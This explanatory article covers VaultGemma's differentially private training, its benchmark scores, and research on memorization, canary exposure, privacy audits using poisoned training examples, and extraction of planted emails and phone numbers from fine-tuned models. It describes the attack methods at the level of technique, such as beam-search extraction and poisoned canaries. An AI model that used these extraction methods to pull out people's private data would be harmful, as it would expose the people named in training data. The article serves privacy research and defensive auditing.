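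VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens during training, or roughly four passes through its data. That is more than 25 times the 2 trillion tokens that Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. At an estimated 6 operations per weight per token, VaultGemma's training took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Under the non-private rule, the same compute would train a model with about 50 billion weights.

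### Scores against non-private models

The table gives percentages of correct answers. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a short scene, and PIQA tests physical common sense. ARC has school science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and TriviaQA has factual questions. The first three columns of scores are from *VaultGemma*. The last column is from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, and shows the scores of a small version with 1.3 billion weights.

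| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | GPT-3 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 54.7 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 75.1 |
| ARC, easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 53.8 |
| ARC, challenge | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 35.5 |
| BoolQ | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 19.7 |

The gap to Gemma 3 is widest on TriviaQA, where VaultGemma answers fewer than a third as many questions correctly. This fits the pattern of factual errors described earlier, since many of the answers are facts that appear in few training sequences. Another difference in training may explain part of the gap. Gemma 3 1B learned by distillation, which means it was trained to match the output probabilities of a teacher model.

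Google says VaultGemma is comparable to non-private models from "roughly five years ago", based on its similarity to GPT-2. This is somewhat generous. GPT-2 was released in 2019, about six years before VaultGemma in September 2025. Each model scores higher on three of the six tests, but VaultGemma leads by less than one point on the easy ARC questions and BoolQ, while GPT-2 leads by almost nine points on HellaSwag. GPT-2's score on the harder ARC questions is higher than even Gemma 3's, which seems inconsistent with GPT-2's other results.

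The GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020, just over five years before VaultGemma, and its 1.3-billion-weight model beats VaultGemma on all six tests. The GPT-3 model had no worked examples in its prompts, while VaultGemma had five on TriviaQA. The comparison is rough, because small differences in how a test is run can move scores by several points. On HellaSwag and PIQA, though, VaultGemma scores between the two smallest GPT-3 models, which have about 125 million and 350 million weights.

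In the model card, Google wrote that VaultGemma was, to the best of its knowledge, the largest open model pretrained with DP "at the time of release". It still appears to be the largest in late 2026. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first language model of its size trained from scratch with DP. In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues used it as their only example of a privately pretrained model.

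### The memorization test

Google also tested whether VaultGemma would reproduce its training data. The developers took about 1 million samples from across its data sources, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. A continuation counted as an exact match if every token agreed and as an approximate match if it was within an edit distance of 10%. They found no matches of either kind.

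All the earlier Gemma models showed detectable memorization on this kind of test. Google DeepMind found that Gemma 3 memorized less than its predecessors, and that approximate matches were on average about 24 times as common as exact ones. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe and still produced no exact or approximate matches, so DP is the most likely explanation. Its small size may have helped a little, since the smallest Gemma 3 model also memorized less than the larger ones.

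If the samples were random, finding none in a million means the true rate on this test is probably below about 3 in a million. This is weak evidence about unusual texts that occur many times. A million samples are less than 0.01% of the training sequences, so a passage that occurred in 1,000 sequences would have had only about an 8% chance of being in the test.

The result also depends on the decoding method. This kind of test normally uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token and so produces only one continuation per prompt. A user who samples from the model can get many continuations. Greedy decoding may therefore miss a memorized passage even if the passage has a high probability.

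Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The probability of an exact continuation is easy to compute by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token. The total probability of near matches is harder to compute because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than 10^12 variants that differ in at most two places. Estimating it by sampling is also slow, since a reliable estimate of a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 100,000 samples.

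Their method searches only the most likely continuations. At each step it keeps 20 partial continuations, extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, and keeps the best 20. After the last step, it adds up the probabilities of the candidates within five token edits of the original. The total is a lower bound on the chance of near-verbatim extraction, and computing it takes about as much work as generating 20 samples. The search rarely drops a strongly memorized passage, because a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 must have an average per-token probability of at least about 0.87, which keeps it near the top at almost every step.

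Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding missed it because the most likely continuation ended with an ellipsis instead of a period. Counting near matches raised the chance of extraction to at least 71.6%. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (2026), a companion article, notes that greedy tests also give the same yes-or-no result for a passage that appears in about one of every two samples and one that appears in about one of every 500.

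Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from its training data. For sampling, they counted a sequence as extractable if the chance of extracting it was at least 1 in 1,000. The table gives the share of sequences each method found extractable.

| | Exact matches only | Near matches included |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

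Google's test already included near matches, so the relevant comparison is between 1.62% and 2.57%. At those rates, a greedy test would miss more than a third of the extractable sequences. The gap would probably be smaller for a model of VaultGemma's size, because Cooper and colleagues found that it grew with model size. All the models in their main experiments were trained without DP, so their results don't show that VaultGemma leaks. But they do mean that finding no matches in one greedy test doesn't rule out extractable text.

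### What the privacy unit leaves out

The formal guarantee doesn't depend on any particular attack, but it covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also drew more heavily on sources it considered better, so a document could appear in the training data up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee treats each repeat as a separate privacy unit.

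Suppose a document containing someone's random nine-digit number entered the data seven times, in seven different sequences. Group privacy raises epsilon from 2 to 14. The chance of recovering the number is then at most about

e^14 × 10^-9 ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%, and the delta term adds only about 0.002 percentage points. For a number in one sequence, the bound was about 7 in a billion, so the repeats have raised the limit by a factor of more than 100,000. A 0.12% chance is still low, and the actual risk may be far below it. But the calculation assumes that the number occurs in no other document. With two such documents, the bound would no longer limit anything.

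The same problem affects people whose details are spread over many pages. A phone number in the footer of every page of a website, or a private matter discussed by several people in a forum, can appear in dozens of sequences. In its announcement of *VaultGemma*, Google says that protecting all of a user's data together would be better when data is clearly linked to users. Web text rarely is, because pages often don't identify their authors, let alone everyone they mention.

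The guarantee also excludes the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which Google had built without DP for earlier models. It covers only pretraining, so fine-tuning VaultGemma on new records without DP leaves those records unprotected.

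## Testing private models with planted secrets

Google's memorization test relied on text that happened to be in VaultGemma's training data. In a more controlled test, the tester plants an invented secret, or canary, in the data and attacks the trained model. The tester then knows the secret and how many copies the data contains, and can compare it with similar secrets that were never in the data to see how much an attacker could have guessed anyway.

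### The exposure score

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" in training data, choosing the digits at random. After training, they ranked the canary against every sentence with the same opening and a different number, from the most probable under the model to the least. They defined the canary's exposure as

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank).

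A nine-digit canary has a billion possible values, so one ranked first has an exposure of log2(10^9), or about 30 bits. A canary ranked 1,000th has about 20 bits, and one in the middle of the list has 1 bit, which is typical for a number that wasn't in the training data. Each extra bit halves the guesses an attacker needs when working down the list.

A single copy was enough to make a canary the most probable candidate in a network with only about 600,000 weights, trained on 5 megabytes of financial news. In one such model, the canary was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Greedy decoding from the opening words would still have missed it, because the most likely first digit, 0, was wrong. Carlini and colleagues found such canaries by searching through extensions of the most probable partial numbers. This took about 100,000 queries, instead of the billion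 needed to test every number. Across many models, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. These estimates can exceed the true maximum of 30 because they come from a fitted curve.

Common defenses against overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, did not stop the network from memorizing canaries, but DP-SGD did. Exposure fell from 31 without DP to 1.1 at an epsilon of 0.65, while test loss rose from 1.17 to 1.69. Even at an epsilon of a billion, where the guarantee is meaningless, exposure was only 2.8 and test loss was 1.26. This was an early sign that DP-SGD can protect better than its guarantee implies, though it came from one canary in one small network.

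*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the exposure score, applying the same formula to codes planted in fine-tuning data. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidate secrets, so a score of 10 can mean complete memorization in one test and very little in another.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound on epsilon

Exposure doesn't translate directly into epsilon. A privacy audit tests the guarantee itself by measuring how well an attacker can tell whether particular examples were in the training data. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) trained many models on a clean dataset and many on the same dataset with poisoned examples designed to leave a detectable trace. They then used a test to flag the models that seemed to have trained on poisoned data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned models the test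 flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models it flags.

The definition of DP limits how far apart these rates can be. If S is the set of all models that the test would flag, and the datasets differ by one example, the definition becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose a test flags 40% of the poisoned models and 1% of the clean ones, and delta is negligible. Epsilon must then be at least ln(40), or about 3.7, so a developer who claimed an epsilon of 2 would be wrong. If the poisoned dataset contains k copies of the example, the auditor has to divide the bound by k, because the two rates can differ by more under group privacy.

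The true rates are unknown, so the auditor uses the cautious end of a confidence interval for each. The number of models therefore limits the epsilon that an audit can certify. With 500 models of each kind and a perfect attack, the TPR could be as low as 98.9% and the FPR as high as 1.1% at 99% confidence. The lower bound on epsilon is then 4.54, even if the training had no privacy protection. At 95% confidence it is about 4.9. To certify an epsilon of 8 at 99% confidence, an auditor with a perfect attack would need about 16,000 models of each kind.

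Jagielski and colleagues ran their audits on small classifiers for three datasets: photographs of T-shirts and trousers, photographs of airplanes and cars, and shopping records. They found that existing attacks did badly against clipping. One standard attack adds a white square to the corner of some training images and changes their labels. It relies on large gradients, which clipping shrinks. On the clothing images, it gave a bound of at most 0.11 even without any noise.

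"Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning: How Private is Private SGD?" introduces an attack that finds the direction in which the training data varies least and places the poisoned example there, with the label the model considers least likely. Ordinary examples rarely push the model in that direction, so the poisoned example's gradient stands out even after clipping. The experiment used 500 clean and 500 poisoned models to choose a threshold for telling the two apart, and another 500 of each to measure the test's error rates.

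At a theoretical epsilon of 4, this attack gave a lower bound on epsilon of 0.46 for a small neural network trained on the shopping records, compared with 0.04 for a standard membership inference attack. On the clothing images, the best lower bound at the same theoretical epsilon was 0.89, when every model started from the same initial weights. Random initial weights made the models differ from one another, which partly hid the effect of the poisoned examples.

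The gap between a measured epsilon of 0.89 and a guaranteed 4 could mean that the model is more private than its guarantee, or that the attack is weak. Later attacks narrowed the gap. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose the initial weights to make the attack as easy as possible, which the privacy proof permits. At a theoretical epsilon of 10, they measured 6.48 on handwritten digits and 4.96 on small color photographs. Earlier audits had come close to the theoretical value only when the attacker could see inside the model and insert arbitrary gradients.

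An audit is better at refuting a privacy claim than at supporting one. If the audit's lower bound on epsilon is above the claimed value, either the proof or the program is wrong, apart from the small chance of error that the confidence level allows. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) mentions incorrect noise and faulty clipping as errors that audits can uncover. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds rounding errors and poor handling of random number seeds. These errors may not affect the model's accuracy, so ordinary testing can miss them. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) recommends that developers include audits in their routine software tests.

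A low bound proves much less, because a better attack might raise it. Jagielski and colleagues compare auditing to codebreaking, where failed attacks give some confidence in a cipher but don't prove it secure.

### Auditing language models

Training a thousand language models for one audit usually takes too much compute. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, describe an alternative that Steinke and colleagues introduced in 2023. The auditor prepares many canaries, includes each one in the training data with probability one half, and trains only one model. The auditor then guesses which canaries were included, and may skip any they are unsure about.

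Each guess starts from even odds, so when epsilon is 2 and delta is zero, the recovery bound limits its chance of being right to 88%. If an auditor gets 95 of 100 guesses right, epsilon is at least about 2.2 at 95% confidence. A positive delta makes this lower bound on epsilon somewhat smaller.

Single-run audits take less compute, but they used to give weaker bounds. All the canaries affect the same model, so the guesses aren't independent and the usual statistics don't apply. Xiang and colleagues note that earlier single-run methods gave bounds below the true epsilon even in an idealized test with Gaussian noise, and they closed this gap with a better statistical analysis. Liu and Xiong designed canaries that interfere less with one another. On both image and language tasks, their single-run audits matched the bounds from thousands of training runs.

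The choice of canary matters as much as the statistics. Ordinary sentences make weak canaries because a pretrained model already predicts them fairly well and other training examples teach similar patterns, so adding one to the training data changes its probability very little.

One solution is to use text that the rest of the data doesn't affect. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) describes audits of Gemma 2 whose canaries were tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda, Tang and colleagues built canaries from new token sequences. At a false positive rate of 1%, their attack detected 49.6% of the included canaries in a small Qwen model trained without DP, while the previous method detected 4.2%. They also measured an epsilon of about 1 for a language model with a theoretical epsilon of 4, without training extra models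 or seeing the intermediate steps of training.

The table compares these lower bounds with the theoretical values.

| Audit | Training data | Theoretical epsilon | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Shopping records | 4 | 0.46 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Clothing images, fixed initial weights | 4 | 0.89 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Handwritten digits | 10 | 6.48 |
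| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Small color photographs | 10 | 4.96 |
| Panda and colleagues | Text | 4 | About 1 |

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, object that sequences of this kind could not occur in real user data. They also found that a canary can be too strange to learn easily. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails with LoRA, which trains only a small module, the module had difficulty learning strings of random tokens unless the data contained many copies of them.

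They instead had a language model write invented office emails at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The emails were odd enough to leave a trace in the trained model but close enough to normal language for LoRA to learn. The highest temperatures worked best for membership inference. For extraction, in which the model had to complete the last 10 tokens of a 60-token canary, moderate temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 worked best. These canaries outperformed random tokens, real emails, invented personal details and unusual token pairs modeled on those of Panda and colleagues.

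The difference matters most for a model with weak protection. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B with a noise multiplier of about 0.004, far too low for a meaningful guarantee, and trained until its loss matched that of ordinary fine-tuning. Only the high-temperature canaries revealed leakage above the level they considered worrying, equivalent to an epsilon of about 1.1, so the model would have passed an audit that used any older type. The low exposures that Carlini and colleagues measured at enormous epsilons may therefore partly reflect a weak test. Even so, this little noise reduced leakage considerably compared with clipping alone.

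Boglioni and colleagues optimized the canaries by calculating how small changes to each one would affect the outcome of training. In some cases this more than doubled the measured epsilon, but they tested it only on image classifiers.

All these methods require access to the training data before training begins, so outsiders can't use them on a finished model such as VaultGemma. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* proposes avoiding this requirement by using identifiers that already occur in the data.

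### Repeated emails and phone numbers

Audits of this kind mostly measure whether an attacker can detect a canary. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested whether an attacker can extract one, and how the number of copies affects this. Their 800 secrets were email addresses and phone numbers, each with its preceding text. They put each secret into the fine-tuning data 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The other 75,000 examples trained the models to classify news, judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and list the personal details in a passage.

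The researchers fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion weights with LoRA, three times each, under three conditions: ordinary training, clipping without noise, and DP-SGD at epsilon 5 and delta 10^-5. The attacker gave the model the text that preceded a secret, and the attack succeeded if the secret appeared anywhere in the output. The table gives the percentage of secrets extracted with greedy decoding.

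| Model | Training | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Clipping only | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Clipping only | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Ordinary | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Clipping only | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
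| VaultGemma-1B | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| VaultGemma-1B | Clipping only | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |
| All four | DP-SGD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repetition caused the leaks. When Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets with different numbers of copies, the extraction rate rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten.

Clipping alone was unreliable. It delayed extraction in LLaMA and Gemma-2, but both models still leaked every secret at 50 copies, and Gemma-3 leaked more than it did with ordinary training. Without noise, nothing hides the copies' contributions as they add up.

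None of the 9,600 extraction attempts on models trained with DP-SGD succeeded. Of these, 2,400 targeted secrets planted only once, which the ordinary models hardly leaked either. The 960 attempts on secrets planted 50 times are the most informative. Sampling ten outputs for each secret also recovered none of them, and neither did greedy attacks on models trained at epsilons of 3 and 8.

The guarantee doesn't explain this result. At 50 copies, group privacy raises epsilon from 5 to 250, which is too large to rule anything out, and the delta for the group is above 1 at just four copies. The protection against heavily repeated secrets is therefore an experimental finding, and a stronger attack could overturn it.

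Private training made the models much less accurate. The table gives MNLI accuracy in percent, first with the same settings for every model and then with settings chosen separately for each one. Each MNLI question has three possible answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Model | Shared settings, no DP | Shared settings, epsilon 5 | Separate settings, no DP | Separate settings, epsilon 5 |
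|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 78.8 | 47.4 | 79.5 | 47.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5 | 73.8 | 87.2 | 79.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6 | 58.0 | 80.6 | 72.4 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1 | 32.4 | 59.9 | 36.7 |

These losses may be larger than DP requires. The shared settings used batches of only 64 examples and a low learning rate, whereas private training works best with large batches and high learning rates. Earlier private fine-tuning had lowered RoBERTa-large's score on the same task by only two to four points. For Gemma-2 and Gemma-3, choosing separate settings recovered a good part of the loss.

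Fine-tuning settings also affect leakage, because a model that learns less from its data memorizes less of it. When all four models were fine-tuned without DP using the same settings, VaultGemma seemed the safest, but it had also learned the least. When each model had its own settings, still without DP, VaultGemma leaked 96% of the secrets planted ten times, and Gemma-3 leaked 94%. VaultGemma's private pretraining gave no visible protection to secrets added during fine-tuning.

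The same problem affects the DP-SGD result. VaultGemma's private version did little better than guessing on MNLI, so its failure to reveal phone numbers is weak evidence of privacy. Gemma-2 provides stronger evidence. With separate settings at epsilon 5, it reached 79.2% on MNLI and scored 0.96 out of 1 at listing personal details, yet it leaked none of the secrets at 1, 10 or 50 copies. Noor and colleagues did not include a comparison with ordinary models stopped early at the same accuracy, which would show how much of the protection comes from DP itself.

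They also tested whether common privacy scores could predict which planted secrets would leak. They measured this by the probability that a leaked secret has a higher score than one that didn't leak, so 50% is no better than chance. Across the models trained without noise, this probability was 69% for both the model's loss and the exposure score. It was only 54% for a recent membership inference method, although with separate settings the same method had distinguished planted secrets from unseen ones very well in three of the four models.

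This fits the proof that memorization scores don't always predict extraction. It is also compatible with Carlini and colleagues' finding that exposure predicted extraction almost perfectly, because they ranked each canary against other numbers in the same sentence, while Noor and colleagues ranked theirs against different secrets in different texts. A secret can score well in the second comparison because its text is easy to predict, even if the model assigns a higher probability to another phone number in the same place.
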